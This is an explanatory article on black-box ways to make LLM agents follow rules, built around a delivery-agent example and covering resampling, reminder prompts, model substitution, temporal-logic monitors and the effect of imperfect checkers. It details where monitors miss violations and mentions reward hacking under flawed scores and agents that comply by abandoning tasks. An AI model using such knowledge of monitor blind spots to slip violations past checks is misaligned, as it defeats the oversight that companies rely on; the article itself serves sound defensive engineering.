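# Best-of-n resampling, constraint-guided prompting and model substitution as black-box ways to reduce rule violations by language models

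## The problem: making a model follow rules without access to its weights

A language model generates text from its input using its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Many companies build products on a model that somebody else trained and runs. Each product has its own rules, such as checking a customer's identity before refunding or keeping replies under a hundred words, and the model will sometimes break some of them even when they are written in its instructions. The owner of the weights can try to correct this through training. A company without access to the weights must use black-box interventions, which change the model's input, the choice among its outputs, or which model answers.

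In best-of-n resampling, the system draws n answers from the same model and keeps the one that a check rates most compliant. Constraint-guided prompting changes the input by adding text that names the rule at risk and asks the model to comply. Model substitution replaces the output with one that should comply better, either from another model or from the same model under a different prompt. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) tested all three on the same tasks in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*.

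### Black-box access

Black-box access lets a person only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) takes the term from security and software testing. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind its choice of words. White-box access is full access, including to the weights, and it allows fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the terms differently, classing a firm that deploys another company's model as a grey-box investigator because the firm holds its own logs, prompts and records of tool calls. Such a firm still cannot see into the model or alter it, and the three interventions have to work within that limit.

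Alamdari and colleagues describe black-box access with the equation oₜ = M(hₜ). At step t, the model M receives the history hₜ, which contains all earlier inputs and outputs plus the newest input iₜ, and returns an output oₜ. Someone without access to the model's weights can still intervene at three points in this process. Constraint-guided prompting rewrites iₜ. Best-of-n resampling draws several outputs oₜ from the same history and picks one; the outputs can differ because the model is partly random. Model substitution replaces M with another model M′.

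Most firms have no deeper access partly because, as *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes, the most powerful models run on their vendors' own machines and answer only queries. Usage figures are consistent with this, though they count text rather than firms. *State of AI* (2026) analysed the traffic of OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many vendors' models, and found that closed models still handled most of it. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, had reached about a third by late 2025, but that traffic also came through an interface. Downloading and retraining an open model takes hardware and skilled people, and Alamdari and colleagues argue that market forces push companies without strong in-house expertise to adopt AI anyway.

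Vendors' fine-tuning services have let customers train some models without access to the weights, but OpenAI is withdrawing this option. On 7 May 2026 it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will be unable to start new jobs. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced fine-tuning for one Claude model, the most compact of its family, and only on Amazon's platform.

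Callers are also losing some of the controls available without access to the weights. According to OpenRouter, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, the setting that controls how random outputs are. Resampling needs varied outputs, because five near-identical ones leave little to choose from; Alamdari and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 when they resampled. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error when a caller writes the opening words of the model's answer for it, and Anthropic recommends putting instructions in the system prompt (the standing text that precedes every conversation) instead. Callers therefore have to rely more on plain prompt text to guide the model.

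### Constraints on one output and on a sequence

A constraint is a stated rule that an output or a sequence of actions must satisfy. A length limit applies to a single output, so counting that output's words is enough to check it, regardless of earlier outputs or actions.

Checking the rule "verify identity before refunding", by contrast, requires the history of the agent's actions, because the refund itself looks the same whether or not the agent verified anything. (An agent is a language model that works in steps, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again.) Alamdari and colleagues give other examples from commerce: do not ship until payment is confirmed, do not let transactions exceed an account's daily limit, and pay every valid invoice eventually. A "before" rule is broken at an identifiable step, but the invoice rule is never definitely broken unless it has a deadline,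 because the company could still pay later. To handle both kinds, Alamdari and colleagues allow a rule to be satisfied, violated, or neither yet at any point in a run. They write the rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about the order of events.

Their delivery task, cut down a little, makes a good example to carry along. One truck must bring five packages to the same destination. On each turn the agent outputs a single action: LOAD a package, DRIVE to another location, UNLOAD a package, or DELIVER it, which completes the job for that package. When all five have arrived, it outputs DONE. Among the rules is one about order: deliver package 2 before package 1. (The original has more, including package 3 before package 2 and several on how to fill the truck.)

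Suppose the agent loads package 1, drives to the destination and unloads it while package 2 is still at the pick-up point. The agent hasn't broken the rule yet, because the rule restricts only delivery. The obvious next action is DELIVER package 1, which is valid and earns credit for the task but breaks the rule irreparably. The same output would have been fine if package 2 had already arrived. To comply, the agent has to drive back for package 2, which takes time and earns no immediate credit. An intervention has to stop the agent from delivering package 1 at this step.

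### Checkers and the unmodified baseline

A checker decides whether an output breaks a constraint. It can be code, a classifier (a small model trained to sort text into categories) or another language model. A few lines of code can check a word limit. The delivery rule needs code that keeps track of which packages have arrived. "Greet the customer warmly" probably needs a language model, because no simple program recognises warmth.

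Language models are unreliable at checking rules about the order of events. When Alamdari and colleagues asked models whether one event followed another in a long log, the smaller models became less accurate once the events were about ten steps apart, and eventually did little better than guessing. Larger models handled that rule but struggled with a more complex one. The researchers instead had a language model label what happened at each step and a logic program check the order. Wrong labels can still cause errors, and the six models they tried as labellers were right only 77% to 79% of the time in the delivery domain, compared with 98% or 99% in a simulated science laboratory.

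A checker can also run at different points. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses τ²-bench, a set of simulated airline and shop conversations in which an agent reads and edits a customer database under a written policy. The benchmark separates tools that only read from tools that write, so a program can tell exactly when the agent changes the database. The study compares checks at that boundary with language-model judges and the benchmark's own scoring, using human labels as the reference.

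Any test of an intervention uses a checker both to guide the system, by choosing which draw to keep or when to send a reminder, and to score the result afterwards. If the same fallible checker does both, the violations it misses get past the intervention and are also left out of the score. Alamdari and colleagues avoided this problem in scoring by using code that reads the true state of the simulated world, but most real products have no such code.

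The score should be compared with that of the unmodified baseline, which is the same model, prompt and task with no intervention. In the experiment by Alamdari and colleagues, the baseline agent receives the rules at every step, with an instruction to follow them, so any improvement comes on top of the effect of ordinary instruction. If the baseline agent were not given the rules, any reminder of them would seem very effective by comparison.

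The baseline also has to be rerun alongside each intervention, because random variation between draws can otherwise be mistaken for an effect. Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, tested two cautionary instructions on agents that receive advice from other agents, and paired each with a new run of the original prompt made at the same time. A baseline rate holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) points out that many deployed agents are instructed to keep going until the task is done, and that rates measured without such pressure may understate violations in autonomous use.

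### What a violation rate counts

A violation rate is the share of outputs, steps or runs that break a constraint, and the three can differ enormously for the same behaviour. Take an agent that breaks a rule on 2% of its steps, in runs of 30 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of a clean run is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. So about 45% of runs contain at least one violation. In general the share is 1 − (1 − p)ˢ, where p is the rate per step and s the number of steps:

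| Violation rate per step | Runs of 10 steps with a violation | Runs of 30 steps | Runs of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |

An intervention can look more effective when violations are counted per step than when they are counted per run. Halving a per-step violation rate of 10% lowers the share of 30-step runs with a violation only from 96% to 79%. To keep 95% of such runs free of violations, the per-step rate would have to fall below 0.2%.

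The independence assumption is often wrong, because an agent that has misread a rule is likely to break it repeatedly in the same run. If the average violation rate is 2% per step, the share of 30-step runs with at least one violation could be as low as 2%, if a few runs go wrong at every step and the rest are clean, or as high as 60%, if no run goes wrong more than once. Converting between per-step and per-run violation rates therefore requires knowing how the violations cluster.

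Some studies also count each rule separately at each step, which lowers the violation rate further. A single 30-step run under ten rules has 300 opportunities for a violation. If the model breaks one rule on each of six steps, it has violations in 2% of opportunities, 20% of steps and 100% of runs.

### Why violations need a task score beside them

A violation rate means little without a measure of how much of the task the agent completes, because any intervention that makes an agent less likely to act will lower the rate. For example, a delivery agent that outputs DONE on its first turn never delivers package 1 too early, but it also delivers nothing.

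Zhu's scoring measures both policy violations and task completion. An agent chooses one of three scripts: check the prerequisite and then act, act at once, or do nothing. Code then runs the chosen script in two copies of a small simulated world, one where the prerequisite, such as an approval, is in place and one where it is missing. Acting at once completes the task in the first world but breaks policy in the second. Doing nothing breaks no policy but completes no task. In teams of four agents, on tasks where the acting agent could find a safe route by itself, 21.4% of runs without the prerequisite broke policy when the agent received its teammates' recommendation. Hiding the recommendation reduced this to 1.0%, but it also reduced task success in the world where the prerequisite was in place. Zhu constructed the tasks to produce such contrasts, so the percentages don't show how often real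 products fail.

Task scores can also credit an agent for doing nothing. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, grades a customer-service agent by comparing the final database with the correct one. When a customer asks for something the policy forbids, the correct database is the unchanged one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later put the retail figure at 5 of 115 tasks.

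The opposite error is to credit a run that reached the right result but broke a rule. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into gates, pieces of code that block forbidden tool calls. Without the gates, 52 of the 239 retail runs that passed the benchmark's scorer contained a violation; with them, 11 of 229 did. The study therefore reports safe completion, the share of all runs that pass without a violation, which rose from 41.0% to 47.8% in retail although slightly fewer runs passed. The size of this gain depends on how one reads the policy's clause on confirmation. If every action needs its own confirmation, the gain is 6.8 points. If one confirmation may cover a batch of actions, the agent's safe completion was already 47.1% without the gates, and the gain nearly disappears.

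A highly compliant system can also be of little use. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software. Agents broke no prohibitions in 91.2% of 2,640 trials on tasks that had them, and most failures on those tasks came from work the agents left undone or did wrongly. For some tasks, however, not finishing is the right outcome. *Unfinished-Bench* gives agents tasks they can finish only by breaking a rule, so a compliant agent has to stop and report back.

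Model substitution is the most exposed of the three interventions to this trade-off, at least in the form that Alamdari and colleagues tested. Their substitute model receives the rules and the list of past actions, but no instruction to perform the task. If package 1 has been unloaded and package 2 is still at the pick-up point when the model is asked for the next action, its prompt gives it a strong reason to avoid DELIVER package 1 but no particular reason to drive back for package 2.

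## How the three interventions work, step by step

To stop the delivery agent from delivering package 1 too early, a system must detect that the agent is about to break the rule and then obtain a different action. Alamdari and colleagues do both with TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), a program that runs alongside the agent and repeats the same loop at every step:

1. Sample several possible continuations of the run and estimate the risk that the agent will break the rule within the next few steps.
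2. Ask the model for its next output.
3. If the estimated risk has reached a threshold, intervene and replace that output.
4. Turn the final output into true or false statements, such as "the agent has delivered package 2".
5. Use those statements to update the rule, so that it covers only what the agent still has to do, and report whether the rule is satisfied, violated or neither yet.

The three interventions differ only in how they replace the output. To estimate the risk at the start of the loop, the program has to decide whether each sampled continuation breaks the rule, so it uses the same labelling and updating as at the end.

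### Labels and the residual formula

A labeller takes the history of inputs and outputs and returns the statements that are true at the current step. Code can do this when outputs have a fixed format, as the delivery actions do. For free text, the labeller can be a classifier or a language model that checks whether the agent's action satisfies a given statement.

Two statements are enough for the delivery rule. Let D₁ stand for "the agent has delivered package 1" and D₂ for "the agent has delivered package 2". In linear temporal logic, the rule can take this form:

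R = (not D₁) until D₂

"A until B" means that A holds at every step until B becomes true, and that B eventually becomes true. R therefore also requires the agent to deliver package 2 at some point, which is already part of the task.

After each step, the program rewrites the rule into its residual formula, which is what remains to be satisfied. This rewriting technique, LTL progression, splits a formula into a part that the current step settles and a part that concerns later steps. For "until", the split is:

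A until B = B now, or (A now, and "A until B" from the next step on)

The program fills in the "now" parts with the labels and simplifies the result. Suppose the agent has just unloaded package 1 at the destination while package 2 is still at the pick-up point. The first row below shows the update for that step, and the other two show what would follow from each possible delivery.

| Action | D₁ | D₂ | Rule after filling in the labels | Residual formula |
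|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNLOAD package 1 | false | false | false or (true and R) | R: neither satisfied nor violated yet |
| DELIVER package 1 | true | false | false or (false and R) | false: violated |
| DELIVER package 2 | false | true | true or (true and R) | true: satisfied |

The delivery rule stays the same until a delivery settles it, but other residual formulas change as the agent acts. For example, one rule in the simulated science laboratory requires an agent that opens a door to go through it at the next step. When the agent opens a door, the residual formula becomes "go through the door now, and keep following the door rule afterwards".

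Many monitoring programs compile each rule in advance into an automaton, a fixed diagram of states and transitions. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because people can read a residual formula and a company can add or remove a rule without rebuilding anything. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which also keeps one residual formula for each part of a rule and updates it after every event. The work per event does not grow with the length of the run, since the formula contains everything about the past needed to check the rule.

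If the labels are correct, progression reports a violation only when no continuation could satisfy the rule, but the report can come late. For example, a badly written policy might require the agent to deliver package 3 eventually and also forbid it from ever delivering package 3. No run can satisfy this policy, but progression leaves the formula unchanged until the agent delivers the package. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which uses a logic solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. A solver should detect the contradiction at once. Such cases are probably rare, and for most rules the two methods give the same result at the same step.

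No sampled continuation can break a rule that requires something "eventually" but sets no deadline, such as the invoice rule. The estimated risk is therefore always zero, and TRAC would never intervene to get an invoice paid. Xiao and colleagues handle these rules with a check at the end of the session. ContrAgent lists whatever is still outstanding, prompts the agent to do it, and records a failure if the agent does not.

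Wrong labels can have lasting effects because the residual formula replaces the original rule. If the labeller wrongly reports that the agent has delivered package 2, the formula becomes true and the monitor will miss an early delivery of package 1. To limit this, the version of TRAC that intervenes resets to the original rule after every "satisfied" or "violated" verdict.

Restarting also changes what counts as a violation. D₁ stays true after an early delivery, so the restarted rule fails again at every step until the agent delivers package 2, and one mistake counts several times. If the labels instead marked only the moment of delivery, the early delivery would count once, but a correct run would fail. After the agent had delivered package 2, the restarted rule would require it to deliver package 2 again before package 1. Comparing violation rates between systems therefore requires knowing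 how each one defines its labels and whether it restarts its rules.

### Estimating the risk of a violation

A predictive monitor estimates the probability of a violation within the next few steps. Engineers have built such monitors for other kinds of software, usually from a formal model of how the system behaves. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes Pro2Guard, which does this for a language-model agent by representing its behaviour as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. Ferrando instead proposes using a language model to generate likely continuations and a formal monitor to check them. TRAC works similarly, using the agent's own model to generate the continuations.

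From the current history h, the program samples m continuations, each k steps long. It labels every step and progresses a copy of the residual formula through each continuation. The estimated risk is the share of continuations that break the rule:

risk(h) ≈ (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ) / m

Here vⱼ is 1 if continuation j contains a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose the program samples ten continuations of three actions each after the agent has unloaded package 1. In seven of them, the agent breaks the rule by delivering package 1 before package 2, so the estimated risk is 0.7. If the trigger threshold is 0.5, the program intervenes.

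With few samples, the estimated risk depends heavily on chance. If the threshold is 0.5 and the true risk is 0.3, the estimate will reach the threshold about 16% of the time with five samples and about 5% with twenty. Alamdari and colleagues look three steps ahead in their experiment but report neither the number of samples nor the threshold.

More samples cannot correct a difference between how the model predicts and how it acts. In the experiment, the agent acts at temperature 0.2, but the monitor samples at 0.8. A model chooses between possible next words by giving each a score, and the temperature T divides these scores before they become probabilities. The odds between two options at temperature T are therefore the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. To simplify, suppose the agent has only two options, DELIVER package 1 and DRIVE back to the pick-up point, and treat each as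 a single word. The table shows how often it would choose DELIVER:

| At temperature 1 | When the agent acts (0.2) | When the monitor samples (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88% | 62% |
| 40% | 12% | 38% |

The monitor's estimates are too close to 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 would miss the first case, where the agent breaks the rule 88% of the time, and a threshold of 0.3 would trigger in the second, where it breaks the rule only 12% of the time. Sampling at the agent's temperature would remove this bias, although a system would then need more samples to detect unlikely violations.

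In each continuation, the program gives the model empty inputs after the first step, so the model writes several actions in a row without seeing their results. This matters little for the delivery agent, because loading a package or driving a truck has a predictable effect, but a customer-service agent would have to guess what the customer will say. Ferrando suggests discarding unreliable predictions and going back to ordinary monitoring, which judges only what has already happened, but TRAC has no such fallback for its estimates.

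Lowering the threshold catches more violations but causes more false alarms, which are triggers on steps that would have been compliant. Even a perfect estimate produces some false alarms, because an agent with a 60% chance of violating a rule at the next step would still comply 40% of the time. A false alarm that triggers a redraw mostly wastes computation, but one that switches to a model without the task instructions can replace a useful action with a useless one.

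Predicting several steps ahead can make compliance much easier. Just after the agent loads package 1, its likely next actions are to drive, unload and deliver. A three-step monitor can predict the violation while the truck is still at the pick-up point, where the agent can also load package 2. A one-step monitor would trigger only at the destination, and the agent would have to drive back. The earlier trigger is better timed, even though the strict definition counts it as a false alarm because driving breaks no rule.

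Alamdari and colleagues describe the trigger in two ways. In their definitions, the program evaluates the output the model has just proposed. In their full algorithm, it estimates the risk from the history before the model proposes an output, so the output doesn't affect whether the algorithm intervenes. Suppose the estimated risk is 0.3, below the threshold, and the model then proposes DELIVER package 1. The algorithm lets the action through and records a violation afterwards. If the estimate is 0.7, the algorithm intervenes even if the model proposes driving back for package 2.

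ContrAgent would block the early delivery. It checks each proposed tool call before the tool runs, by progressing the residual formula as if the call had happened. If the result is false, Xiao and colleagues' system rejects the call and restores the previous formula, so the rejected call does not affect later verdicts. For a "before" rule, this check needs no sampling or threshold, and it misses a violation only if a label is wrong. A company that must enforce such rules would do better to start with this check and add prediction for early warning.

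TRAC's algorithm also accepts whatever output the intervention produces. The same paper's definition of an intervening monitor requires the replacement to have no more predicted risk than the original, but the algorithm doesn't check this. Best-of-n resampling meets the requirement if the original output is among the candidates. A reminder or a substitute model can produce an output that is as bad as the original or worse, and only a second check would catch it.

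### Resampling

Alamdari and colleagues define their resampling intervention as rejection sampling, in which the system draws outputs one at a time and keeps the first that the checker accepts. However, they test best-of-n resampling, which compares a fixed number of outputs. In their tests, the system draws five outputs and keeps the one with the fewest predicted violations.

Suppose package 1 has been unloaded at the destination, package 2 is still at the pick-up point, and the five draws are, in order: DELIVER package 1, DELIVER package 1, DRIVE to the pick-up point, DELIVER package 1, LOAD package 1. Rejection sampling stops at the third draw, the first that breaks no rule, and the agent drives back. Best-of-five rules out the three deliveries but leaves DRIVE and LOAD tied because neither breaks a rule, even though LOAD would only put package 1 back on the truck. The agent acts only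 after the system has chosen an action, so the rejected deliveries do no harm.

The paper does not specify how TRAC breaks ties. A system could take the earliest of the tied outputs. If the checker only passes or fails outputs, best-of-n with this tie-break returns the same output as rejection sampling whenever at least one of the n draws passes. Choosing at random among the tied outputs, like taking the earliest, would favour whatever the model produces most often. To prefer DRIVE over LOAD on purpose, the system needs a second score for progress on the task.

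A checker that counts violations can also rank outputs that all break some rule, but a plain count may rank them badly. The original delivery task has three overlapping rules about where to load packages: only in the first area of the truck, only in the first two, and only in the first three. Loading a package into the third area breaks two of these rules, while delivering package 1 too early breaks only the rule about delivery order. If those were the only candidates, best-of-n would choose the early delivery. A company that cares more about delivery order than loading would have to give the delivery rule more weight.

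The two-option example shows how much resampling depends on temperature. An agent that chooses DELIVER 60% of the time at temperature 1 chooses it 88% of the time at 0.2. At 0.2, five independent draws would all be DELIVER about 54% of the time, compared with about 9% at 0.8. Raising the temperature also makes the model more likely to produce other poor actions, including ones that comply with every rule but don't advance the task. A larger n gives the model more chances to produce a compliant output, but helps little when the model makes the same choice almost every time.

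If every candidate breaks a rule, best-of-n still returns the least bad one, so a violation gets through unless the system also checks the winner. Rejection sampling has no output to return in that case and could run forever without a limit. Kamath and colleagues limit the number of attempts, after which Agent-C returns an error action that does nothing and that no rule mentions. On the delivery step, this would prevent the early delivery for one turn, but the agent would face the same choice on the next. Ferrando describes RvLLM, a system that can decline to answer after a violation. A rule in ContrAgent can require the system to block the call, redirect it to a safe alternative or pass the decision to a person.

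Black-box access also limits how finely a system can resample. With an open-weight model, Agent-C checks a tool call while the model is still writing it and can go back to regenerate a single argument or function name. This requires the probabilities of all possible next words, which commercial providers do not reveal. For closed models, Agent-C has to discard the whole call and ask for another, even if only one argument was wrong.

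### Constraint-guided prompting

TRAC selects the rule that the agent is likely to break and expresses the rule's residual formula in ordinary language. It then adds this reminder to the prompt and has the same model generate a new output. On the risky delivery step, the reminder could be "Do not deliver package 1 until you have delivered package 2." The template that Alamdari and colleagues use begins with "VERY IMPORTANT" and includes an instruction to double-check that the response complies with the text that follows.

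The reminder goes into the newest input, just before the model chooses its action, whereas a standing instruction stays in the same place in every prompt and usually covers all the rules. The delivery agent already receives its full list of rules at every step, so the reminder adds no new rule. The reminder can help only by drawing attention to one rule at the right moment or by stating that rule in a more useful form.

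Whether the reminder is more useful than the standing instruction depends on the residual formula. For the delivery rule, the formula has not changed since the start of the run, so the reminder just repeats the rule with more emphasis. The reminder helps much more with the door rule, because it can turn a general instruction about what to do whenever the agent opens a door into an instruction to go through this door now. For a rule that requires a sequence of actions, the residual formula leaves out completed actions. If the agent must pick something up and later put it down, the reminder after the pick-up need only mention putting it down.

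Unlike standing instructions, reminders also depend on the monitor. If the monitor underestimates the risk, the model receives no reminder. If the threshold is so low that the monitor triggers at every step, the reminder becomes another standing instruction and loses the advantage of timing.

On the delivery step, the model may respond to the reminder by driving back for package 2, since it still has the task instructions. But the reminder only forbids delivering package 1, so the model has to work out the alternative itself. ContrAgent's messages can include the required next step. For example, when an agent tries to issue a refund without approval, the system rejects the call with an instruction to check the policy first. A similar message for the delivery agent would include an instruction to fetch and deliver package 2.

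Xiao and colleagues send this message after blocking the call, so the refund cannot go through even if the agent ignores the message. TRAC's reminder lacks this protection because the program accepts the model's second answer without checking it. ContrAgent can also prompt the agent before it makes a mistake. If a rule requires a certain tool immediately after some event, the system prompts the agent to call that tool as soon as the event occurs and rejects any other action.

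A reminder can also prevent the violation without getting the task completed. In simulated healthcare tasks, Xiao and colleagues found that the agent sometimes didn't try again after receiving the message about a blocked call, even though it was free to. The delivery agent could fail in the same way if it output DONE after a reminder, following the rule but leaving the package undelivered.

Systems can combine reminders with rejection sampling. When a closed model proposes a forbidden tool call, Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C gives it feedback, asks again and checks the new call, up to a limit on attempts. The feedback means the model isn't choosing from the same prompt again, but it also makes the prompt longer with each attempt. Designers must also decide whether to leave old reminders in the history. "Do not deliver package 1 until you have delivered package 2" can stay without doing harm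 because it includes the condition that ends it, but "Do not deliver package 1" could discourage the agent from finishing the job after package 2 has arrived.

### Model substitution

A substitute that is a different model and follows rules more reliably can receive the same instructions as the original, so it can pursue the task as well as comply. Alamdari and colleagues' definition allows such a model, but their experiment uses the original model with a prompt that describes it as a safe model and asks for one action that complies with the rules. Any improvement in that experiment comes from the new prompt, since the weights are the same.

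On the risky delivery step, this rules-only substitute could comply by driving to the pick-up point, putting package 1 back on the truck, or driving somewhere irrelevant. Its action affects the rest of the run.

TRAC switches models for one step at a time. The original model then resumes, with the substitute's action recorded in the history as its own. If the substitute drove to the pick-up point, the original model can load package 2 and continue. If the substitute put package 1 back on the truck, the original model may unload it again, which recreates the same risk and triggers another switch. The models could repeat this cycle until the run ends, without breaking a rule or delivering a package.

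A permanent switch would avoid the loop, but the rules-only substitute has no goal and would probably never complete the deliveries. Permanent switching makes sense only with a substitute that also has the task instructions. A company could also switch for a limited period, for example until the residual formula becomes true, but the substitute would again need the task instructions. For the delivery rule, the substitute would stay in charge until it had delivered package 2, after which the original model could safely deliver package 1.

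The substitute also needs enough history to judge what is allowed. Without a record of past actions, it could not tell whether the agent had already delivered package 2, and DELIVER package 1 might look acceptable. The residual formula could supply this information in a single line, because it contains everything about the past that matters for the rule. To choose an action that is possible, the substitute must also have the locations of the truck and the packages. The published prompt does not describe the current situation, so the substitute has to reconstruct it from the list of past actions, which is manageable after three actions but harder after thirty. A customer-service substitute would also need the customer's requests and the results of earlier database searches, because what it should do depends on them too.

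### What each intervention changes, needs and risks

Rejection sampling has its own row because it fails differently from best-of-n when no draw complies.

| Intervention | What it changes | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n resampling | The choice among n outputs from the same model and prompt | Varied outputs, a checker that can rank them and a rule for ties | All n outputs break a rule and the least bad one goes through, or the winner complies but does nothing for the task |
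| Rejection sampling | The same choice, made one output at a time | Varied outputs, a pass-or-fail check, a limit on attempts and a fallback action | It reaches the limit without a compliant output, so the agent stalls or hands over to a person |
| Constraint-guided prompting | The newest input, which gains a reminder of the rule at risk | A monitor that picks the right rule in time and a clear translation of the residual formula | The model breaks the rule anyway, or complies by giving up on the task |
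| Model substitution | The model that answers, or the prompt it answers from | A more compliant substitute with enough history and, for useful actions, the task instructions | The substitute chooses a compliant but useless action, or the original model recreates the risk at the next step |

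## What theory predicts: repeated draws, imperfect checkers and the break-even point

With a perfect checker, best-of-n resampling fails only when all n draws break the rule. If each draw breaks it with probability v, independently of the others, all n do so with probability vⁿ. A model that breaks the rule 20% of the time would have no compliant answer among five draws in only 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, of cases. This improvement takes five times the computation and depends on the draws being independent, which they rarely are.

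### Repeated draws in unequal situations

The draws themselves are independent, because the model produces each one from the same prompt without seeing the others. The doubtful assumption is that v is the same everywhere. Some situations tempt the model to break a rule far more than others, and the average of vⁿ over unequal situations is always higher than the average v raised to the power n. The table shows the share of situations in which every draw violates, for three models that all violate 20% of the time on average:

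| How the violations are spread | 1 draw | 2 draws | 5 draws | 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every situation: 20% of draws violate | 20% | 4% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| Half the situations: 40% violate; the rest: none | 20% | 8% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| A fifth of the situations: all violate; the rest: none | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The delivery agent is close to the last row. On most steps it cannot deliver package 1 too early, but on the risky step in the two-option example it does so 88% of the time at temperature 0.2, and all five draws do so about 54% of the time. If a tenth of its steps are like this, the average violation rate is 8.8% per step. The simple formula predicts that five draws will reduce this rate to 0.0005%, but they would reduce it only to 5.4%.

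A company can test for this by drawing only two responses in each of a sample of real situations and counting how often both violate the rule. If the average violation rate is 20%, a result near 4% suggests that the rate is similar across situations, while a result near 20% means that further draws are almost useless.

### Errors by the checker

Real checkers reject some compliant outputs and accept some violating ones. Suppose that 20% of drafts violate a rule, and that the checker accepts 95% of compliant drafts and 10% of violating ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 800 comply and 760 of these pass, while 200 violate and 20 of these pass. So 20 of the 780 accepted drafts, or 2.6%, break the rule. In general, if the checker accepts a share a of compliant drafts and a share f of violating ones, the violation rate among accepted drafts is:

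v × f / (v × f + (1 − v) × a)

The number of draws does not appear in this formula. Rejection sampling discards the 220 rejected drafts and draws again from the same mixture, so more attempts make it likelier that the system finds a draft that the checker accepts, but they don't change the chance that this draft is a violation. Only a better checker lowers that chance. Halving f to 5% reduces it to 1.3%, whereas accepting every compliant draft reduces it only to 2.4%.

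The constant 2.6% again assumes that situations are alike. If they differ, more draws make the accepted outputs worse:

| How the violations are spread | Violations among accepted outputs: 1 draw | Up to 5 draws | No limit | Situations with nothing accepted after 5 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every situation: 20% violate | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0.05% |
| Half: 40% violate; the rest: none | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
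| A fifth: all violate; the rest: none | 2.6% | 9.3% | 20% | 12% |

In the last row, the model cannot produce a compliant output in the bad situations, so each extra draw there only adds another chance that the checker will accept a violation. With one draw, 2% of all situations end in a violation and 22% end with nothing accepted. With five draws, 8% end in a violation and 12% end with nothing accepted. A company with a safe fallback, such as passing the case to a person, may prefer to stop after one or two draws.

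Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They tested models on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems, with the original unit tests as the checker. They then used much larger test suites to determine which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger ones. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited draws could not match a single attempt by a stronger one, because the stronger model's first attempts were correct more often than the weaker model's accepted programs. With a poor checker, this favours model substitution over resampling.

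The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones also rose with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a model that divides problems into easy and hard ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they set the share of hard problems at 42%. The model solves an easy problem 87% of the time and a hard one 13% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following chances for each attempt, provided that the tests have rejected all earlier ones:

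| Attempt | Problem is hard | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| Second | 83% | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| Third | 97% | 15% | 21% | 58% |

A rejection is evidence that the problem is hard, and by the third attempt, a program that the checker accepts is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should therefore stop after two attempts, even when computation is free. When a wrong program was assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit in the measured results was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with more attempts for some models and slowly for others, and the researchers could not explain the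 difference.

These experiments concern incorrect code rather than rule violations, and the checkers never rejected a correct program. But the argument applies to any checker that accepts some violations. A word counter makes no such errors, but the labellers in the delivery experiment were right less than 80% of the time, so an f of 10% may be optimistic for rules that depend on a language model's labels.

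Wrong acceptances matter less with few draws. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that they lower the success rate by at most n × f, where n is the number of draws and f is the average share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts. If f is 1%, five draws lose at most 5 percentage points compared with a checker that accepts no wrong outputs. If f is 10%, they lose at most 50 points.

Running the same checker twice helps less than two independent checks would. If the checker's errors were independent, requiring two passes would reduce the 2.6% in the example to 0.3%. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* treats repeated checks of one output as dependent, which is reasonable because a labeller that has misread a message once will probably misread it again. It is better to use a different kind of checker for the second check.

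### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-n often uses a graded score, such as a predicted number of violations or a rating from another model. The output with the best score may be good, or the checker may have overrated it. As n grows, overrated outputs have more chances to be selected. Researchers call this reward hacking, although the model that writes the outputs has not learned to exploit anything. According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), most studies of best-of-n assume an accurate checker. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that selection by a flawed score suffers from reward hacking when n is large.

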